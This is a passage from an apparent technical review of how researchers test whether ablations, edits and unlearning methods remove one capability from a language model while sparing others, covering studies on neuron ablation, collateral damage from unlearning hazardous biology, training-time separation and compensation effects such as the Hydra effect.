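The pattern held, since silencing one domain's neurons lowered scores in the other domains by no more than 0.7 points on average, but most of the effect disappeared. Silencing the formal neurons lowered the model's scores on formal tasks by only 6 to 8 points, so it could still solve nearly all the problems it could before. The 25.9-point average is good evidence about which neurons carry the information that distinguishes one answer from another, but it greatly overstates how much capability the model loses without them.

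The method also can't detect some of the neurons that two domains share. Suppose every arithmetic and physics problem needs a certain neuron, but the neuron responds identically to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Its attribution is zero, so the method never selects it, and swapping its activity between the two prompts would change nothing. Two domains could share many such neurons and still look separate.

Another possible explanation is that tasks in the same domain have similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best prompt-based grouping scored 0.39, while the grouping based on shared neurons scored 0.78. Prompt wording therefore explains some of the pattern but probably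 not all of it.

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, an old, small model that fails most of the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between language and everything else. They take this as evidence that the other divisions come from the ability to solve the problems. But this is a weaker control than the comparison of prompts, because GPT-2 mostly favoured the same answer for both problems in a pair, so there was little difference in its answers for attribution patching to explain.

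### Language units and random units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, compared their ablations with random ones. Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences and during lists of non-words. The researchers similarly gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the units (the numbers each layer passes on to the next) that responded most strongly to sentences relative to non-words.

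The researchers then ablated up to 1% of the units in ten models, choosing those with the strongest preference for sentences. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random units three times. Ablating just 0.125% of the sentence-preferring units lowered language scores by 0.8 standard deviations, against 0.1 for random units. After they ablated 1%, a Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they ablated random units instead.

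The damage doesn't come just from losing that many units, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that it might come from losing unusually important units that have nothing special to do with language. A few units in a language model have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just storing their values imprecisely can ruin the model. They argue that a search for differences in activity tends to find these outliers, and that setting them to zero would wreck any ability.

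This objection is somewhat weakened because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides each difference by its variability. A unit therefore doesn't rank higher just because all its values are large. But the selected units could still include outliers, and a random sample of the same size would contain few of them. A better control would ablate units whose activity is equally large but similar for sentences and non-words.

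The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Ablating those units hurt performance on difficult mathematics problems more than on easy ones in three of the ten models. They looked for units for reasoning about other minds by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and found specialised units in four of the ten. They used only one benchmark for each ability and tested no model with more than 13 billion weights.

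Their language ablation was also far from selective. They acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input and so can't perform any task posed in words. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still calculate and reason, but no such dissociation appeared in these models.

This seems to contradict the finding by Han and colleagues that ablating language neurons lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. But the two studies ablated different things that they both called "language". Units that distinguish sentences from gibberish may be necessary for reading any question, whereas neurons that distinguish "is" from "are" matter mainly for choosing a word. The models in the later study were also larger. A claim to have removed "language" from a model therefore has no clear meaning unless it specifies the tests that define language.

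### Parts that are enough

Ablating a part can hurt a task even if the task also depends on many parts nobody has found. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for parts that are sufficient. They searched for each task's circuit, the smallest set of connections that can still do the task when everything outside it carries activity from a contrasting problem. They scored circuits by faithfulness,

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀),

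where m is the intact model's score, m₀ is its score when all its activity comes from the contrasting problem, and m_C is the score with only the circuit working normally. A circuit that reproduces the whole ability scores 1. The researchers accepted circuits that reached 0.85.

The experiment covered five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five formal tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented word. Five functional tasks tested uses of language, such as tracking which object is in which box or naming a country's capital.

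The formal circuits overlapped little with each other, though they should have overlapped heavily if the models had a single region for the form of language. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 26% and 20% of their connections. Every circuit also included all of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. This is consistent with the separate neurons found by Han and colleagues, since two tasks can use different neurons in the same layer.

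The researchers then ran each task's circuit on other tasks. A formal circuit had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on another formal task, and a functional circuit had 0.14 on another functional task. On tasks of the opposite type, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. So there was a division between form and function, but circuits transferred poorly even between tasks of the same type.

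Hanna and colleagues also found that basic attribution patching was often inaccurate. They used a refined version that measures the slope at several points between the two problems, but even this version ranks connections better than it measures their effects. The ablations by Han and colleagues confirm that the neurons they selected matter, but don't test any neurons the estimate missed. Missed neurons are a concern for a team that wants to remove a capability, because the model may still be able to perform the task with the neurons that remain.

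### Subtracting the worst side effect

Averages over many control tasks can hide severe damage to one of them. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, uses a measure that avoids this:

selectivity = damage to the target − largest damage to any other group of tasks tested.

The study ablated attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. It measured damage as the fall in the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In Qwen, for example, ablating five heads caused damage of 1.875 on calculations with clock times and at most 0.486 on any other group. The difference, 1.389, is the selectivity. On average, the probability of the right answer fell to about 15% of its original value for clock times and about 62% for the worst-affected other group.

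Six groups of tasks (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, times and facts) made 18 combinations of model and target. Quirke found a cleanly selective set of five heads for 13 of them. In two more, the ablation damaged the target but also had broader effects, and in the remaining three it failed the test for selectivity.

This is a stricter measure than the gap between a target and an average control, but a high value still doesn't show that the controls were spared. Damage of 5 to the target and 3 to a control gives a selectivity of 2, even though the control is also badly damaged. Searching for the heads with the highest selectivity also tends to pick heads that scored high by chance, especially with only 25 questions per group. Quirke partly addressed this by comparing the selected sets with random sets of heads, and found the selected sets unusual in the combinations checked.

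The task that an ablation damages most is also only the most damaged of those tested. One attention head in Qwen accounted for most of the arithmetic result, but further tests of the model's generated answers showed that the damage was not specific to arithmetic. The head mainly helped the model produce its answer.

Quirke then asked whether the selected heads carry the computation they seem necessary for. The most important head for clock times looked like a good candidate because a simple classifier could read task information from its activity, and restoring its normal activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. If the head carried an instruction to add, moving its activity from an addition problem to a subtraction problem should make the model add.

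The move raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but activity from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.338, so the effect wasn't specific to addition. None of the heads tested this way cleanly transferred a computation, although the full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations. Positive controls worked in some settings but failed in the most relevant one, where the prompt contains an explicit instruction to perform a different operation. The result therefore doesn't rule out that some part of the model carries the instruction.

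What an attention head does matters even to researchers who only want to remove a capability. If the head maintains context or helps produce answers, other tasks probably depend on it too, and the researchers should choose control tasks accordingly.

### Lesions that mostly cause general trouble

Some researchers have reported that damaged language models reproduce recognised types of aphasia, the language disorders that follow brain injury. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* describes a more detailed test, in which researchers made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion weights each. Each lesion zeroed 25% to 100% of one weight matrix in the attention or feed-forward part of one layer. Another language model then checked the outputs for symptoms clinicians use to describe aphasia. It also checked 6,000 samples of human speech for the same symptoms, most from people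 with aphasia.

Attention and feed-forward lesions produced symptoms at similar rates, with at least one symptom in 56.8% and 59.4% of responses respectively. The mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward lesions led to vaguer and more formulaic answers, while attention lesions affected fluency and word forms more. This difference remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone doesn't explain it. But they concede that they did not perfectly match the lesions for functional impact across all models. The difference is also small, and it is between overall symptom profiles, not between one ability lost and another spared.

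Most of the resemblance to human aphasia disappeared in the details:

| Symptom | People | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

In a smaller sample that human experts scored, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did. Some of the repetition may occur because the models always chose the most probable next word, which encourages loops. Still, a lesioned model that sounds like a patient with a particular aphasia may have lost something quite different from what the patient lost.

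Models with 7 billion weights showed no detectable symptoms after damage to a single layer, perhaps because other layers made up for the loss (self-repair). Damaging several layers together did produce symptoms.

General damage is harder to dismiss in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. The researchers concede that it may partly explain the effect of their core lesion, which zeroed the top 1% of weights by importance across English, Chinese and French. The models' ability to predict brain activity fell by 60%, but in one model perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing at random from that model's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens would have given a perplexity of only about 150,000. A model this damaged would do worse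 on almost any measure.

The researchers recommend varying the amount of damage and comparing lesions that target different weights but harm text prediction equally. Their lesions to weights that mattered mainly for one language are more convincing. These left the models working, and each reduced the accuracy of brain-activity predictions most for native speakers of the matching language. General damage alone wouldn't produce that pattern, although the English and French lesions each affected predictions for the other language's speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

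### Training an edit to be selective

Instead of looking for parts to disable, researchers can train a small change to the weights that lowers the target score and preserves everything else. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, do this with a low-rank edit. For a weight matrix W, the edited version is

W + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the rank and α sets the strength. With r = 2, B has two columns and A has two rows. A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million weights, and a rank-2 edit can alter all of them using only 8,192 adjustable numbers. The researchers apply such edits throughout the model, on the theory that a capability is spread over many parts but needs only a few directions in each.

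Training minimises the difference

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer).

For example, if the task is to translate "hello" into French, the aim is to make the model as likely to choose "adios" as "bonjour". However, the formula as printed doesn't stop at equality, and minimising it further would make the model prefer the wrong answer. Other terms keep the edit small and limit its effect on ordinary text.

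The main experiment removed five capabilities, one at a time, from a model with a billion weights. Accuracy on each targeted capability fell by between 20 and 43 percentage points. Perplexity barely moved from its original 11.1, and the average score on 24 held-out tasks, originally 0.50, stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. Eight other methods did worse. One raised perplexity to 210 when the target was the ability to identify who receives an object in a sentence.

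But the edit and its evaluation use nearly the same measure. The target score is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and training reduces that same preference. The test questions were new, so the model hadn't just memorised which answers to avoid, but the result shows only that training can weaken this preference on questions of the same kind. The other eight methods located important components and then added noise to them, without training to preserve other abilities, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of such training than of where capabilities are located.

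Fu and colleagues also tuned every method's settings to maximise the target loss multiplied by the average score on other capabilities. They tuned on separate development data, which prevents the crudest kind of overfitting, but the settings still favour the two measures they reported.

An average over 24 tasks can hide the loss of one. If the model scored 0.50 on every task and then fell to zero on one, the average would drop by only 0.02. The actual average dropped by 0.03 after the removal of common-sense reasoning. The 24 tasks also include translation, moral reasoning and analogical reasoning, which were among the capabilities targeted for removal. A table with one row for each removed capability and one column for each task would show whether each edit harms its own target more than the other targets, as in the experiment by Han and colleagues.

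The tests of the target capabilities were also small. Each capability dataset had 200 to 400 questions, with a tenth used for testing. With 40 test questions, a fall from 80% to 60% has a standard error of about 10 points. This is a practical concern because the results vary considerably. When common-sense reasoning was removed from the same model, the drop was 21 points in the main comparison and 36 in a comparison across models.

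When the researchers varied the rank of the edit, common-sense accuracy fell by 21 points at rank 2 but only 3 points at ranks 1, 4 and 8. They interpret the weaker removal at higher ranks as evidence that capabilities occupy few dimensions. But a rank-4 edit can make any change a rank-2 edit can, so its weaker effect must come from the training, the settings or noise in the test.

Finally, the researchers tested the capability they meant to remove differently from those they meant to keep. For the target, they compared the probabilities of two given answers. For the 24 other tasks, they had the model write an answer and checked it. A model that no longer prefers "bonjour" to "adios" when scored on those two words might still write "bonjour" when asked to translate a sentence, and only a written-answer test of the target would reveal this.

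## Does unlearning spare what lies close to its target?

Unlearning often damages knowledge close to its target. Several common methods leave a model's score on a broad exam almost unchanged but ruin many of its answers to harmless questions on neighbouring subjects. Researchers can easily miss this damage because they usually measure only the target and average performance across many subjects.

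### One score for forgetting, one for everything else

Most unlearning methods adjust the model's weights to make a single sum as small as possible. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give a general version. Without an optional term that keeps the weights close to their original values, it is

J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r.

L_f is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and L_r is low when it does well on the retain set. The two λs set the balance between the two terms.

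After training, researchers typically report a forgetting score and a retention score. For hazardous biology, the forgetting score is often accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions on topics related to bioweapons. The retention score is often accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Like Fu and colleagues' average over 24 tasks, the MMLU score can hide heavy losses in a few subjects.

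Unlearning can damage knowledge close to its target. When Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed hazardous biology knowledge from three models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, MMLU scores fell by 4 to 5.6 points. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop. This implies that accuracy fell by at least 15 points on those subjects (0.57 × 4.0 / 0.15 ≈ 15), compared with 1.2 to 2.8 points on the rest.

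Xu and colleagues recommend measuring three things separately: what remains of the target, how well the model performs on what it should keep, and how much it has changed outside the target. They also recommend setting a threshold for each in advance, so that a good average can't make up for serious damage in one place.

### Harmless questions next to the target

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for such damage directly. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that can't be answered from the forget set, and that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly. They had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If a forget-set text explained how to mix the ingredients of a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking.

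Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless answer. None of the original models' answers to these questions got a 1.

| Unlearning method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Adjacent questions graded 1 after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPOGD | 53.5% | 53.6% | 31.7% |
| LLMU | 53.5% | 51.2% | 38.5% |
| RMU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 45.7% |
| GAKL | 53.5% | 51.6% | 75.2% |

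RMU, the only one of the four methods that Ko and colleagues used on hazardous biology, pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set text towards a random direction. It also keeps activity on retain-set text close to its original values. Text that resembles the forget set but not the retain set has little protection. After RMU, the model couldn't give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, although its MMLU score had fallen by only about one point.

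The RMU figure is based on 105 questions and the others on 161. Ko and colleagues also report a failure rate of 98.7%, with 74 of 75 questions getting the lowest grade. But they had trained a model to write questions that the RMU model would fail, and kept the ones that earned the highest reward for failure. The result shows that such questions exist, but not how often a user would ask one. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that process images as well as text.

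Ko and colleagues could not repair the holes without creating new ones or bringing back harmful answers. When they retrained an unlearned model on the questions it had failed, its answers to the adjacent questions recovered fully. But the share of forget-set prompts that drew harmful answers rose from zero to 10% with one form of retraining and 90% with another. They then added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. Harmful answers stayed at zero over three rounds, but each round produced new holes.

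### Forgetting too much and too little at once

An unlearning method can damage knowledge close to its target without removing the target. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tried to make a model forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. They tested each fact with three kinds of question. A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, a reverse question gives the fact and asks for the event, and an indirect question describes the disaster without naming it. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the answers shows that the model still knows it. They also asked about things the model should still know, including other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight.

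The first step was to train five existing unlearning methods on a simple dataset modelled on an earlier benchmark. The dataset contained only direct questions about the disaster and questions about related topics that the model should retain.

| | Disaster facts revealed by direct questions | Disaster facts revealed by any question | Other facts about the shuttle | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
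| Original model | 92% | 100% | 44% | 86% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 16% | 0% | 64% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 88% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 16% | 85% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 12% | 87% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 0% | 84% |

Someone who saw only the direct questions and the general-knowledge score would conclude that RMU had worked almost perfectly. But every fact about the disaster was still available through some other question, while the model could no longer answer anything about the shuttle that it was supposed to keep. (The shuttle scores are all multiples of four, which suggests only 25 questions, of which the original model could answer 11.)

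Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on a better dataset, whose forget set included reverse questions and whose retain set included facts very close to the disaster and questions with similar wording. With GradDiff, the share of facts revealed by at least one question fell from 16% to 4%, and average accuracy on everything the model should keep rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. With PDU, the share of revealed facts fell from 92% to 36%, and retained accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.8%. With NPO, the model forgot far more but retained slightly less than it did with the earlier dataset. After RMU, the questions still revealed every fact.

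The same algorithm can therefore look indiscriminate or fairly selective depending on its training data. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude that reported results across the field depend on how researchers construct the target, what data they retain and how they test for recovery. A claim that a method is selective is incomplete unless it specifies the forget set and retain set.

Better data and a better method can limit the damage. Peleg and colleagues' method, JensUn++, trains the model to reply that it can't verify the information. After a Llama model unlearned four topics in turn, its score on the facts closest to the targets fell from 44% to 38.7%. A Mistral model's score fell further, from 38.7% to 29.3%.

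### Words that trigger the damage

Some of the damage depends more on wording than on subject. After training on the simple dataset, all five existing methods failed when Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". RMU was triggered by every capitalised "Challenger" but not by the word in lower case.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) designed the BLUR benchmark partly around this weakness. It covers cases where forget and retain material overlap. One of its tests replaces wrong options in ordinary multiple-choice questions with terms from the forget set. In one algebra question, the wrong answer "2" becomes "Mpro", a term from the biology texts. This doesn't affect the mathematics, but some unlearned models start to answer such questions incorrectly or at random.

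Another BLUR test combines a question about something the model should have forgotten, such as Harry Potter, with one about something it should still know, such as *His Dark Materials*. Unlearned models gave significantly less of the information they were supposed to keep on these combined prompts than when asked the second question alone. Hu and colleagues found that existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and that simple methods such as gradient ascent (ordinary training in reverse) often matched or beat newer ones. A two-part prompt might be harder for any model, so the fairest comparison is with the original model on the same prompts.

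### Damage as a function of distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, replaced the single retention score with a curve. They extracted 584 topics from WMDP-Bio, found the thousand closest Wikipedia articles to each one, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them, 352,961 in total. The ripple effect at distance x is the average loss of accuracy on topics at that distance from the target:

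R(x) = average of [accuracy of original model − accuracy of unlearned model].

All eight unlearning methods tested reduced accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them the loss shrank with distance. With a method called ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased, while GradDiff and TAR reduced accuracy considerably at every distance. ELM's curve of accuracy against distance was almost identical in four model families, which suggests that the curve's shape depends mainly on the method.

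Rinberg and colleagues also found that the unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the closest topics, even though some of the new ones covered the same topic in other words. They conclude that the methods may suppress particular phrasings more than the underlying concepts. So the same curve can show incomplete removal at one end and unwanted damage at the other.

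Low scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer is C in 44% of the questions and A in only 10%. A broken model would therefore score 44% if it always picked C, but 10% if it always picked A. Rinberg and colleagues say that this doesn't affect comparisons with the original model, because both models are given the same questions. That is true unless the unlearned model has started to favour one letter.

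### What "only hazardous biology" can mean

So far we have assumed a boundary between what the model should forget and what it should keep. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines, a question that fits neither set. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is a medicine and could also be a weapon.

A team that says it removed only hazardous biology could mean several things. It might mean that it removed a list of dangerous facts. That claim is easy to test, but Rinberg and colleagues cite an observation by Barez and colleagues that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces of knowledge. The team might instead mean that it removed the ability to carry out a dangerous task. This could require removing some of the harmless knowledge too, and that knowledge may be necessary for medicine.

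The team might also mean that the model can no longer use its knowledge of biology for harm but can still use the same facts for good. Removing knowledge cannot achieve this, because a doctor and a poisoner who ask what botulinum toxin does to a muscle need the same fact. A developer can train the model to answer the doctor and refuse the poisoner, but that changes its behaviour and leaves the knowledge in place.

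The formal definition of unlearning gives another way to decide which losses count as collateral damage. Xu and colleagues define exact unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as training from scratch without the forget set. By that standard, a loss in a neighbouring field is collateral damage only if it is greater than the loss in the retrained model.

A model retrained without the target data would probably lose some neighbouring knowledge too. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. It predicted text about medicine, chemistry and the environment worse than an ordinary model did, even though it had trained on the articles about those subjects. Some damage to neighbouring knowledge may therefore be unavoidable. Retraining a large model to measure this damage is usually too expensive,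 but retraining a small one can give a rough estimate.

### Controls from near to far

Several controls, ordered by how close they are to the target, are the best substitute for one broad control. Four levels of closeness are enough for most purposes. The target might be, for example, knowledge of how to use botulinum toxin as a weapon.

| Level | Example of a control question |
|---|---|
| Same facts, harmless use | How does Botox relax a muscle? |
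| Same field | How do bacteria become resistant to antibiotics? |
| Adjacent field | How do the kidneys help regulate blood pressure? |
| Unrelated field | When did the Roman Republic end? |

Before the test, the team should state at which levels it expects performance to hold. If it means to remove the facts about the toxin, performance should drop at the first level as well as on the target, and the claim of sparing applies only from the second level onward. If it claims to have removed only the harmful use, the first level matters most, because any loss there contradicts the claim.

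The team should also report the loss at each level separately. An intervention that lowers scores by 40, 20, 4 and 0 points at the four levels has the same average loss as one that lowers them by 16 points at every level, even though the first mainly damages what lies close to its target and the second damages the whole model. If the team wants a single summary number, the largest loss among the levels that should be spared is more informative than the average, for the same reason that Quirke subtracted the worst side effect.

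RippleBench can supply questions for each level. For influenza B, its closest topics include other flu viruses, followed by viral pneumonia and avian flu, then rhinoviruses, then herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and finally unrelated topics such as lists of films. The order isn't always sensible. For example, the colour orange ranks as the seventh-closest topic to the herbicide Agent Orange. Rinberg and colleagues asked people which of two topics was closer to a third. Participants agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was very close and the other distant, but only at chance when both were distant. Four broad levels are therefore easier to justify than a thousand fine ones.

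Questions about toxins may also be more fragile than questions about Rome, so the team needs to test randomly damaged copies of the model on every level of question. Some unlearning methods react to words, so the team should add control questions that share only the target's wording. For example, Peleg and colleagues asked about the depth of the Challenger Deep, which is in an ocean trench. They also asked how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres, which has the same form as a question about the shuttle.

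### Training the separation in

Ordinary unlearning starts from a finished model, in which hazardous and harmless knowledge may already share the same weights. Shilov and colleagues instead control where knowledge goes while the model learns it. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, develops an idea from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which limits the parts of a network that each piece of training data can change. For biology, it works as follows:

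1. In every layer, set aside a small biology part: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units.
2. Sort the training articles into three groups: those with a biology label (3.7% of the text), a random 10% of the others, which count as definitely not biology, and the remaining 90%, which count as unlabelled.
3. When the model trains on a biology article, let it use all its weights but update only those in the biology part.
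4. When it trains on an article that is definitely not biology, switch the biology part off, so that the rest of the model has to manage without it.
5. When it trains on an unlabelled article, update everything as usual.
6. After training, set the biology part to zero.

In ordinary unlearning, researchers discover only afterwards whether they could remove the target without harming the rest. Here, step 4 makes that part of the training by having the model practise on other subjects without the biology part, as it will have to once that part is removed.

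The method also works when some labels are missing. Once the biology part has begun to specialise, unlabelled biology text tends to change that part most, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a separate experiment, where they trained a model on English and Spanish stories and then removed its Spanish ability. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training data included only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

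Filtering the training data is the main alternative. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Once finished, it did better in the adjacent fields than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. The method slightly reduced general performance, equivalent to losing about 5% of the computing power spent on training. Their model took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered model and seven times as many as a model treated with RMU.

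These results come from a model with 254 million weights, and they measure how well it predicts text, not whether it can pass an exam or carry out a task. The method removed all of biology by design, including harmless uses of the targeted facts, so the experiment provides evidence of sparing only for adjacent and more distant fields.

Developers also report filtering the training data for their own models. Shilov and colleagues cite 2025 documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, among others, as examples of filtering before training, not of unlearning. Filtering can support the claim that a model never learned something, but not that someone selectively removed it. Filters also harm what lies close to their target. According to Shilov and colleagues, one published filter for hazardous biology catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it discards is harmless.

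### Does separation reduce the damage?

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used Shilov and colleagues' method to test this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models on Wikipedia and applied the masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, so that biology was more separate from everything else in each successive model. They left the biology part in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model.

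For the same amount of forgetting, the least separated model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most separated models under two of the methods. Under the third it lost 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. In medicine, chemistry and the environment, it again lost about four times as much under one method, but the difference was small and uncertain under another and unclear under RMU. Since all six models had the same data and unlearning methods, this is good evidence that shared structure causes some of the damage. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may also have changed other properties of the models.

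A model with several removable parts would allow a stronger test. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a separate module for each category of training data, and reports that switching modules on and off approximates five models trained on separately filtered data. Researchers could remove each module in turn and test the model on every category, which would show whether every pair of categories forms a double dissociation.

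Jin and colleagues tried to add this kind of separation to models that were already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. They added eight experts to every layer and trained the model so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and ordinary text changed only the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light version of RMU to what remained. In Qwen3.5, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the deleted experts back raised it to 80.8%, so those experts held most of the knowledge.

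The study includes a good matched control lesion. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random old experts left it at 78.9% on average. MMLU scores were almost identical after the two deletions (82.3% and 82.4%), so general damage can't explain the difference. But 64.3% is far above guessing, and the RMU step accounted for most of the further fall to 29.6%.

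The separation didn't clearly protect neighbouring subjects. In a third model, Gemma 4, the ten biology and health subjects on MMLU averaged 59.8% after this procedure and 60.4% after RMU alone, which had removed a similar amount of hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues also removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from separate copies of the same models, but their main results give each copy's hazardous-knowledge score only for the domain removed from it. Testing each copy on both domains would show whether the two removals form a double dissociation.

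## How does compensation distort what an ablation shows?

Inferences from lesions assume that damage removes something and leaves everything else working as before. If other parts compensate for the loss, an ability can survive the removal of a part it depended on. An ability can also lose spare capacity without any change in its score. Either effect can lead to a false claim about selectivity.

The neuropsychologists Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart have both stated this assumption, which Caramazza called transparency and Coltheart calls subtractivity. Davies quotes Coltheart's version, in which brain damage can impair or delete components of the mind, so "it can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". If this is right, a patient's mind is a normal mind with something missing, and researchers can work out what the missing part did from what the patient has lost.

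Davies points out that compensation can be compatible with subtractivity. Someone who can no longer recognise faces may learn to recognise friends by their voices, a new strategy that uses components the person already had. This still undermines the inference, because a researcher who only counted how many friends the patient could name might conclude that the injury had done no harm. The inference therefore also requires that the patient still does the task in the old way.

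Reorganization is a more serious problem. If healthy tissue gradually takes on work it never did before, the patient's scores will understate the damage. A healthy region may also stop working normally when it loses its usual input from a damaged one, and the scores then overstate what the damaged region itself did.

Ablation in a language model satisfies subtractivity by design, because every weight outside the ablated part stays the same, and the model has no new parts and no time to reorganize. (Unlearning by further training doesn't guarantee this, since training can add things, such as a habit of refusing.) But the later parts of an ablated model receive different input, so their output changes, and sometimes the change compensates for the loss.

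### Readers who divide the work differently

The same lesion can affect two people differently even if it only removes function. Neuropsychologists assume that all healthy people have the same mental components, but not that each component works equally well in everyone. Plaut (1997), in *Structure and Function in the Lexical System*, used such differences to explain a puzzle about reading aloud.

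Some patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings misread irregular words, for example pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Others with a similar loss read these words correctly. In the triangle model, the direct route from spelling to sound is under little pressure to learn irregular words if the route through meaning already supplies the right pronunciation. Plaut proposed that people differ before their injuries in how much they rely on each route.

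Davies describes how Plaut simulated this by changing two settings in a network, the strength of the help from meaning and the weight decay. Weight decay pulls connections towards zero during training, which limits how much the direct route can learn. When both settings were high, the direct route learned irregular words poorly, and losing the help from meaning would expose this weakness. When both were low, the direct route learned much more, and at the extreme it could pronounce every irregular word without help.

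A researcher who tested only a reader of the second kind might conclude that the route through meaning plays no part in reading irregular words, even though it had contributed before the injury. Nobody measured how the real patients divided the work between routes before they were injured. Researchers studying a language model can avoid this problem because they still have the original model. But two models could also divide their work differently, so the same ablation might spare history in one and ruin it in the other.

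### The Hydra effect

Researchers discovered compensation in language models partly because two measures of a layer's importance gave conflicting results. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model finally turns into a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the highest-scoring token. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use.

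McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a model with 7 billion weights 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation than before.

Some of the later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the model, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused compensation, because it might train a model to work without those units.

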